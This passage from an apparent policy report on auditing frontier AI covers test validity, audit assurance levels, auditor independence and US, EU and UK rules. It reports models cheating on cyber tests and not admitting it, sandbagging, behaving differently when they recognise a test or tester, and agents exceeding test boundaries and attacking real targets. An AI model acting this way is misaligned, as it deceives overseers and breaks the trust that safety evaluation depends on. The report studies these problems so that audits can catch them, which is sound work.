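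Larch would have an incentive to decide that a change was too small to count. The auditors should therefore receive the fingerprints and test results directly, and have the authority to suspend their own conclusion. This requires an ongoing arrangement, but participants in NIST's workshops said outside evaluations are often one-off.

### What nobody can monitor after a download

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of this information. It can't see what people ask a copy on a private computer, whether they have removed the filters, or what tools they have connected to it. A participant quoted by Rao and colleagues called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract".

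The developer can still monitor the copies it runs, and cloud companies may be able to detect misuse on their own servers. Researchers can download publicly shared modified versions and test what they can do. Investigators may also find traces of a model on a computer that an attacker used. These methods give only a partial view and probably miss the people who take the most care to hide.

An organisation that runs an open-weight model for its own work is in a much better position to monitor it. If Tarn used such a model for its forecasts, it could still check their accuracy, the inputs and the agent's permissions. Checking the version would be easier than with a closed model, because the file would be on Tarn's own computers and no supplier could change it without Tarn's knowledge. The loss of monitoring therefore affects misuse far more than reliability.

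## How far can audit results be trusted?

Monitoring can show that a system hasn't changed since its audit, but the audit's result may have been wrong from the start. Flaws in a test can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. In AISI's April 2026 tests of Mythos Preview, a spending limit probably lowered the model's scores, while the simulated networks were easier targets than real ones, which would have raised them.

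### Does the test measure the danger?

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect the construct validity (whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure) and ecological validity (whether its results carry over to real conditions) of their tests.

If engineers invent all the harmful requests in a safeguard test, the results may not carry over to real attacks, because attackers may phrase their requests differently. AISI faced the same problem, known as ecological validity, when it studied whether AI systems admit to being AI. Earlier research had mostly used questions written by researchers or machines, such as "Are you a robot?", often without context. AISI instead asked 784 people from 49 countries how they would try to find out whether they were talking to an AI.

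Cheating undermines construct validity, because a model may pass a hacking test by exploiting a fault in the test itself. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the cheating rates AISI found in its cyber tests, which ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and the more capable ones did not clearly cheat more often.

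Suppose a model passes 190 of 475 runs, or 40%, but cheated on 67 of those. Counting the 67 as failures lowers its score to 26%. That may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. An auditor should report both scores and describe the cheating, since breaking into a scoring program is itself a hacking skill.

According to AISI, models that cheated often didn't mention it in their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked. Testers therefore can't rely on a model to report its own cheating, and someone has to check the record of what it did.

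Scores also depend on seemingly minor choices about how a test is run. In 2025 several governments' AI institutes tested agents together, mainly to study testing methods. AISI cites a finding from earlier joint exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". Auditors can check how much such choices matter by repeating part of a test with different instructions, tools or scoring rules and publishing the range of results.

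### Ability that the testers didn't bring out

A model may fail because the testers gave it too little time, poor tools or unclear instructions. AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its automated tests and found refusals and faults in tool use (*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*). An automatic marker may record either as a failure, even if the model could have done the task.

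The computing budget can affect results just as much. AISI ran leading models on seven sets of tests with different budgets. Larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25%, with especially large gains in cybersecurity and software development, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do*. Tasks that take human experts longer also required more tokens, and newer models gained more from the extra budget.

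A single score at a low budget can therefore rank models in the wrong order, as in this invented example.

| Limit per attempt | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 40% | 30% |
| 10 million tokens | 42% | 45% |
| 100 million tokens | 42% | 60% |

At the lowest spending limit, the newer model looks less dangerous. A note on metrics from METR (2026) suggests that a plain score is good enough when extra spending barely changes it, as with the older model here. When spending changes the score a lot, the measure has to account for spending. The newer model's 60% is only a lower bound, because its score is still rising with spending.

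A low token limit could make a model look much less capable than it is. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest office-network range, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security. The model would probably have failed every time under the 2.5-million-token limit that AISI used for its February estimates of progress.

Testers can never prove they have found a model's full ability. They can raise the budget until the score levels off, then try again with better tools, which may make the score rise again. They should also compare their budget with the resources a real attacker could have.

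### Questions the model has seen before

Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include the questions and answers of published tests. For example, people who solve hacking puzzles often post their solutions. A model that has learned those solutions can score well on those puzzles without being able to solve new ones.

Leakage may explain GPT-6 Astra's much lower score on the version of ExploitBench with newer flaws. Testers can check whether the newer questions are harder by giving both versions to human experts. If the experts score 50% on each while the model falls from 90% to 60%, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the model's drop.

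Leakage in a test of ability makes a model look more dangerous than it is, while leakage in a test of safeguards can make it look safer. If a developer trains a model to refuse the 200 harmful requests on a public list, the model will pass a test that uses the list, but it may answer a harmful request that isn't on it.

Auditors can keep their questions private and replace them regularly. But when they test a model on the developer's servers, the developer receives every question. Auditors therefore need a written promise that the developer won't keep the questions or train on them, and a way to check that it complied.

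### Models that recognise a test

Even a new and secret test can fail if the model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers showed the models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation served a practical purpose or measured performance.

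The answers were scored with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model scored highest within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

These figures probably overstate how often a model notices a test unprompted, because the researchers asked directly. They also depend on the models having answered honestly. About 11% of the variation in scores came from which AI model had written the answers in the real conversations, enough to change the models' ranking.

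A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made remarks such as "I think you're testing me" in about 13% of transcripts from one automated assessment. Anthropic said this didn't undermine its conclusion that the model was safe, but called it an urgent sign that its scenarios needed to be more realistic. At least one outside evaluator has been stricter, declining to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026).

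Some evidence suggests that recognising a test has only a small effect on how models behave. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they seemed to be under observation. It also cites a 2026 finding that a model's remarks about being tested have little effect on what it does. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to test awareness changed the models' safety-related behaviour. Recognising a test can therefore affect results, even if the effect is usually small.

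Auditors can also check a result by weakening the internal signals, repeating the test and seeing whether the model behaves worse. This requires access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models seldom give to outsiders.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. During an AISI cyber test in July 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 reasoned that the website GitHub was probably real. It still seems to have concluded that the software developers it was targeting there were part of the test, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. More realistic tests won't prevent this mistake, and could make it more common if models learn that even convincing situations may be staged.

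### Deliberate underperformance

When an audit is meant to rule out a dangerous ability, the greatest risk is that the model hides it. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test "sandbagging". *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises an experiment in which researchers measured models' normal scores on a multiple-choice exam, then told the models to score at a particular lower level. Models that reasoned better and followed instructions more closely were better at underperforming.

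The experiment shows that models can hold back when told to, but not how often they would do it unprompted. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) mentions reports of models strategically underperforming without such an instruction, and it tests a way to detect this. Psychologists use a similar method to find patients who exaggerate memory problems. Someone who knows nothing will get about 25 of 100 four-choice questions right by guessing. A score of 16 or lower would happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so it suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them.

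This check didn't work well on the small models in the study. When told to underperform, they tended to choose answers in certain positions rather than avoid the correct answer. A normal score on this check is therefore weak evidence that a model is performing as well as it can.

Auditors can also try to recover the hidden ability by training the model further on the task, or by adding small random changes to its weights, which sometimes disrupts the underperformance and raises the score. AISI compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging in December 2025, but *Below-Chance Blindness* still described detection as underdeveloped in April 2026.

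*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes hiding a dangerous ability from holding back effort on safety work, such as a security review. Holding back effort matters to auditors who use AI in their work, because nobody knows in advance how many flaws the AI should find. Auditors can plant some known flaws and check that the AI reports at least those, though it might leave out others that are harder to find.

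### Models that recognise the tester

A model may also behave differently depending on who seems to be asking. In April 2026 AISI reported an experiment in which an agent in a sandbox on its research platform identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite AISI's precautions.

*User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026), a study from the non-profit AI laboratory Transluce, tested whether such recognition changes a model's answers. The researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the user's apparent identity. They presented Claude models with 280 user identities through Claude Code by putting an email address, a folder name and a short note about the user where the model could see them.

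The identities were in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and invented members of the public. Each identity gave the model about 100 items per task. In the first task, Claude chose what to do in a dilemma and said how confident it was that it would really act that way. In the others, it estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to requests that might or might not be harmful.

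| Measure | Average change for well-known people in AI, compared with the public |
|---|---|
| Confidence that it would act as it said | 1.4 percentage points lower |
| Estimated chance of solving hard problems | 1.5 points lower |
| Grades, out of 10 | 0.11 lower |
| How often it reasoned before stating its confidence | 4 points higher |

Unknown staff at the same employers produced smaller changes in the same direction. A few individuals had much larger effects. For Amanda Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, the model's confidence fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. The study found no sign that she or anyone else had sought special treatment.

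The researchers then tested 24 models from six families with the user identified as Askell. Confidence fell in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their visible reasoning, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in 30% of cases. The latest GPT and Claude models mentioned it in less than 3% of cases, though their behaviour still changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, mentioning it in 63%.

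These results matter more for audits of behaviour than for tests of ability. The researchers mostly measured how models answered fixed questions, and they dropped several tasks that showed no effect in early trials. These tended to have fairly objective answers. Whether a model finds a password on a test network is also objective, so a famous tester may make little difference to the result. An average shift of 1.4 points would be far too small to notice in a test of 100 tasks.

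The study still gives auditors a reason not to test only from accounts in their own names. They can repeat part of each test with an ordinary identity and report any difference in the results.

### Should auditors sample models in real use?

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks test environments "cannot be trusted alone". He wants auditors to find a way to sample a model's behavior without the model detecting that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on its identity study, isn't convinced by having people review random conversations. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports his objection that sampling "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

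Sampling a model's behavior in use can show whether it matches the behavior seen in tests. Suppose a model refuses 98% of harmful requests in the laboratory but only 90% of the same requests when testers send them through ordinary accounts. The laboratory figure was too optimistic, and more laboratory testing would not have revealed this. But sampling starts only after people are using the model, and it can't show how the model would respond to a request that nobody has made yet.

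Auditors can partly combine the approaches by taking real conversations with an older model, removing its last answer and having the new model write a replacement. Researchers described this technique on OpenAI's alignment blog in 2025. It lets a developer test the new model on real requests before release, but it requires access to users' conversations. Li and colleagues replaced the last nine messages of conversations and found that the conversations still carried traces of the model that first wrote them. Those traces can affect whether the new model identifies the conversation as a test.

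Steinhardt's objection also applies to this technique, because past conversations contain only what people have already asked. Auditors still need to invent tests for new dangers, and should check how well those tests predict real behaviour by comparing the results with samples of it.

### Tests that wear out

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and two models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI said there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

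AISI's February estimate of the pace of progress helps explain why a test can become outdated so quickly. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it roughly doubles in the five months testers spend building a range. For the test to remain hard for another year, they would have to start with tasks about 12 times as long as current models can manage. A network's difficulty doesn't rise in exact proportion to the time an expert needs, but designers still have to make tests much harder than today's models can handle.

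A solved test still has some uses. The Astra models solved Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol failed it, so AISI could use it to find out when open-weight models catch up with Astra. AISI can also compare the time and cost of each success. But if two future models both solve the test every time, their success rates can't show which is more dangerous. Testers can keep a test useful for longer by making it harder in stages, for example by adding a security team that responds to alerts.

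### When a test exaggerates the danger

Testers often make an attack easier, for example by turning off safeguards or leaving out defenders, to see what the model can do at its best. In its July cyber tests, AISI combined open internet access with disabled filters, which it says does not reflect how the public gets these models. After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a test on an undefended office network, AISI said it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

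Audits can also exaggerate a problem because auditors search for bad behaviour. Suppose auditors try 500 invented scenarios and publish the one in which an agent leaks a password most often, in 60% of runs. The scenario exposes a real weakness, but the agent may almost never leak passwords in ordinary work. Anthropic says how much such a case matters depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model behaves the same way outside an audit. It also warns that differences between models may partly reflect how well the testers found each model's weaknesses.

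Auditors should report the test result unadjusted, say whether each flaw in the test probably makes it too high or too low, and run a more realistic test if the decision depends on the answer. They shouldn't assume that exaggeration in the result cancels out ability they failed to bring out. For example, if extra computing raised a model's success rate on a test network from 60% to 90%, and a security team lowered its success rate against a real company from 60% to 5%, the average of those results would describe neither situation.

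### What an audit report should state

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning behind them and any recommendations. Li and colleagues would add a measure of how easily models recognise each test. To judge a particular result, a reader needs at least the following:

- The exact version tested, and whether it is the one that customers use.
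- Which safeguards were on.
- How hard the testers tried, including the tools, hints, computing budget and any extra training, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped.
- The number of runs, with the result of each.
- What went wrong, including refusals, broken tools, cheating and faults in the test, such as the router mistake that AISI disclosed in Zero Energy.
- The conditions under which the conclusion holds, and the changes that would end it.

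## Who carries out audits, and what does the law require?

An audit report may state which version of a system the auditors tested and which safeguards were on, but the auditors often learn both from the company. If they can't check this information, readers are relying on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for grading audits by the auditors' access, the audit's scope and how much the auditors accept without checking.

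### The four AI Assurance Levels

| Level | Time and access | Scope | What the auditors take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; they can query several versions of the model, switch filters off and read some internal documents | One system | Most of what the company tells them |
| 2 (moderate) | Several months; partial access to the system's inner workings, plus training logs, decision records and staff | One or more systems, and wider company practices | That the areas they sampled are typical, and that the company isn't actively deceiving them |
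| 3 (high) | Several years; full access to models, data and relevant staff | Everything the company does | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Everything, including the computer chips | Very little, though a completely new way of cheating could still escape them |

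Auditors at the first two levels can find mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss a careful deception. At Larch, a fictional company that makes a coding assistant, an engineer had loosened a filter, and a partner firm was using the model with no filter. Auditors at level 1 would test the main product, read what Larch gave them and quite possibly find neither problem. At level 2, they would find the loosened filter by comparing the version they tested with the one customers use, but they could still miss the partner's version if they didn't sample it. At level 3, Larch couldn't keep any version out of the audit. Level 4 is for a company that might secretly train a second model.

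Brundage and colleagues put the best practice of 2025 at level 1. They mention METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report and an outside review of OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, an open-weight model. An audit at this level covers one system for a short time and relies heavily on formal statements by the company's staff. They acknowledge that some other professions would not call that an audit. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

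The higher levels need tools that nobody has finished building. To rule out a secret training run, for example, auditors have to account for all of a company's computing power. Suppose a company owns 100,000 AI chips, and its declared projects account for 92% of the year's capacity. The missing 8% is equivalent to 8,000 chips running all year. Some chips may have been idle or broken, or the company may have used them to train an undeclared model. Auditors can't tell which without records that the company could not have altered. Level 4 adds checks on the chips themselves, including destructive tests on a sample to look for tampering.

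Auditors also need ways to examine a company's most valuable secrets without putting them at risk. The non-profit OpenMined has developed software that lets an evaluator test a model while each side keeps its material private. Anthropic and AISI have tried it, but only on small systems outside commercial use. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon, though they called both dates uncertain.

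By one rough estimate, a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in annual revenue 0.2% of that revenue, so price is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest developers.

### Company teams, government institutes and private auditors

| | Access | Skill | Independence |
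|---|---|---|---|
| Company teams | The most | Know the product best, but may lack specialists in weapons or infrastructure | The least |
| Government institutes | Whatever the company agrees to | Can draw on classified knowledge, but struggle to hire | Independent of the company, but answer to politicians |
| Private auditors | Whatever the contract allows | Varies widely, with few experts available | Depends on who chooses and pays them |

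Internal overseers can have power over a release, whereas outside auditors can rarely delay one. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, said it had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for stronger non-profit control of OpenAI. The public doesn't know when or why the committee made these requests, so the example doesn't show how well it uses its power.

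Government institutes usually need a company's consent to audit its models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with the American and British institutes as voluntary. Even a technically skilled institute could lose access to a developer's next model if it upset that developer.

Private auditors face the same pressure, and their contracts may limit what they can publish. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received a version without guardrails and could read the model's unedited reasoning. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve its published account. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the account, but readers can't tell whether OpenAI's review changed anything important.

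Auditors can also create risks. In August, OpenAI (2026) reported that test set-ups at two outside partners had let its models act beyond the intended boundaries. A company or regulator should therefore check an auditor's security before choosing it for dangerous tests.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed much deeper access for private evaluators. Each frontier company would give an outside team ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not other companies followed.

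He cites the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent. But bank supervisors work for a regulator that can demand documents and impose penalties, and the bank doesn't choose them. Anthropic's evaluators would come from private organisations such as METR and would have only the powers that Anthropic granted.

An evaluator inside the company could still see much that an ordinary auditor would miss. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that embedded evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". At Larch, an embedded evaluator might have heard about the loosened filter on the day of the change. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that giving them a million documents is as useless as giving them none.

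Chiodo nevertheless thinks that sharing an office would make auditors less willing to criticise the company, because its staff would become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A company could replace the auditors every few months to prevent this, but each new team would have to spend time learning how the company works. Having the auditors report to a supervisor outside the company would probably help more, because somebody without friends there would review their conclusions.

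A company's right to redact audit reports threatens independence more directly. Amodei wants Anthropic to be able to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Some redaction is justified, because a public report on biological tests or an unrepaired vulnerability could help an attacker, so Chiodo goes too far in thinking that a company that reserves this right has already given up on safety. But Edwards is right that redaction is partly a political and commercial decision, and a company can easily describe an embarrassing detail as proprietary.

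Brundage and colleagues suggest sending the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. The public would get a summary, and the auditor would have to confirm that it was fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over what to remove.

OpenAI had already tried a short version of embedded evaluation. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring agents. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they worked on OpenAI's devices and under escort. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected safeguards in use, but neither group has verified the fixes.

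The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose what it removed. Outsiders therefore had far less evidence from the pilot than OpenAI did when judging the company.

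### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei's September essay by promising that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
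|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Covers one run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
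| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors get more access than most outside testers do. Depending on the assessment, they can use source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, according to an OpenAI blog post quoted by ITPro. They can also talk to the researchers responsible. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months.

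Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the terms still leave OpenAI in control. OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, and Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI in a separate case.)

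The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but says it falls well short of Altman's promise. The assessors have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and none is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired also see the agreements as a retreat. They may have a grievance, but one of them says he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access after Altman had promised much more.

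The rules on interviews show how partial access can limit a conclusion. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo proves it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it weakens the assessment. This improves on the summer pilot because readers will at least know that something is missing.

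The agreements come close to level 2 of Brundage and colleagues' scale in access but look more like level 1 in scope, since each covers a narrow subject and OpenAI controls much of the sample. None is a full audit of whether models could help with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans an eight-week second assessment with Transluce in early 2027, which would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

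### Who pays the auditor?

A company that pays for its own audit can choose a more lenient auditor next time, so an auditor may worry about losing future work or access even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees may count as a threat to the auditor's independence. That limit is hard to meet in frontier AI. An auditor that worked only for six large developers, each paying the same amount, would get about 17% of its fees from each. To stay under the limit, it would have to find other customers, such as hospitals or banks that use AI.

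Brundage and colleagues also want lead auditors to have no direct stake in the company they audit, and to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. They would allow exceptions for specialists in narrow supporting roles, because so many experts have worked for an AI company or own shares in one. By level 3, they say, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditors. For example, developers could pay into a common fund that a public body uses to hire auditors.

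Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a federal law that would require frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also suggests rating and assigning evaluators to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. The evaluator could not have financial ties to the developer, but a fee paid directly by the developer would be such a tie. Assignment would reduce this problem because evaluators wouldn't lose future work by writing a harsh report.

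### What American rules require

No federal law requires AI developers to have their models audited for these risks. The main federal measures are voluntary, but the states have gone further.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main requirement | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that choose to take part | Early government access to selected models | June 2026 |
| White House Accord | Companies that signed it | Internal controls and outside assessment, without legal force | September 2026 |
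| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties for large ones | Published safety frameworks and test results, plus incident reports | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Annual independent audits | 2028 |

Under Executive Order 14409, security agencies design a classified test of cyber ability and decide which models cross its threshold. The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before any outside partner receives the model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both helps to set the standard and makes the final decision on whether a model meets it. Nobody outside the process can check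 the test for flaws.

The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint research centres that already work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards. These centres have secure buildings, so they could check classified work. They take no money from AI developers but would depend on the government for funding, which makes them a better check on the companies than on the NSA.

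The White House Accord covers more than cyber capabilities but relies on the signatories to keep their promises. OpenAI says its four November agreements support its commitments under the accord. An agreement can satisfy the accord but fall short of Altman's earlier pledge, because an "independent assessment" can involve much less than employee-like access.

SB 53 was the first American law to regulate frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and explain the extent to which outside evaluators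 were involved, though the law doesn't require them to use any.

SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the law, as passed in 2025, counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The July attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met another part of the definition, such as the part covering models that deceive their developer to get around monitoring.

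New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Like SB 53, it limits its main provisions to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to Lawfare. Illinois's SB 315 would require a yearly independent audit, which is the main requirement missing from both laws.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 concern AI auditors. AB 1405 proposed a state register of auditors and a way to report their misconduct. SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI systems, with some protection from lawsuits for certified developers. That protection would encourage companies to seek certification, but also to look for the easiest certifier. Amodei opposes such protection. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him as saying that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability.

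### What Europe requires and Britain requests

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must test the models, including by attacking them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. These requirements took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

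The EU's voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Those that sign it agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a lot if qualified evaluators are scarce. Signatories also agree to monitor models after release and report incidents by fixed deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

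Separate rules cover high-risk AI systems, including those used as safety components in electricity, water, gas, heating or road traffic. Suppliers will have to manage risks, test accuracy and security, monitor the systems in use and report serious incidents. Operators will have to keep system logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee the systems. An amendment from the Digital Omnibus package took effect in July 2026 and postponed these duties to December 2, 2027.

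Suppliers of AI for infrastructure can generally check their own compliance without an outside assessor. The term "safety component" may also leave out important systems. Tarn, the invented grid operator, uses AI to forecast electricity demand. A bad forecast could cause a power cut, but Tarn's supplier might argue that the system plans supply and does not protect equipment or people. If regulators agreed, the supplier would avoid the duties that apply to high-risk systems, even though this is the AI system that most endangers Tarn's customers.

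Britain relies on voluntary testing. AISI has examined many leading models before release, but no British law requires a developer to give AISI a model, answer its questions or delay a release until testing is finished. This has worked fairly well so far, as AISI's cyber and safeguard results show. But a developer with something serious to hide would have the most reason to refuse.

### California's case against OpenAI

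Authorities can also act under general laws that don't mention audits. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first alleges that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second alleges that its unsafe testing was a public nuisance, meaning harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people.

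Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The complaint says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is a count of self-reported losses of control, not of confirmed cyberattacks.

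Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, so the order to change would matter far more. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on either side's claims.

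If California wins its case over the misleading statements, developers would have a good reason to let auditors check their safety claims before publishing them. They might instead publish fewer claims, or avoid audits whose findings could become evidence against them. A legal duty to commission and publish audits would remove the option of avoiding them.

### Should the law require audits?

A weakness of voluntary audits is that the company decides how much to reveal. OpenAI's agreements are among the most ambitious so far, but they fall short of what its chief executive promised two months earlier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, now wants legislation to cover auditing and embedded evaluators. Waiting for a disaster before legislating has also worked badly in the past. Brundage and colleagues note that the United States made approval of new drugs compulsory only after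 a medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937.

Compulsory audits could become a formality. If the law rewards companies for having a written policy, they will write one whether or not anyone follows it. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He takes this as proof that a company can prepare one document for the law and another for its real decisions. Having two documents doesn't prove that either is a sham, but auditors should check which one staff used when they last released a model.

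There may also be too few auditors. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team. Six people will spend four months on Apollo's assignment, which amounts to two years of work for one person. Assessments of that size for each of biological, cyber and infrastructure risks at ten companies would take 60 specialists a year. The field is so small that three of OpenAI's four assessors have staff who co-wrote Brundage and colleagues' proposal.

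If there is a shortage of auditors, audits should start with a few companies while more people are trained, but accrediting weak auditors to meet a deadline would do harm. Brundage and colleagues want an independent body to audit the auditors. They model it on the one the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal, which can inspect an auditor's work and punish failures.

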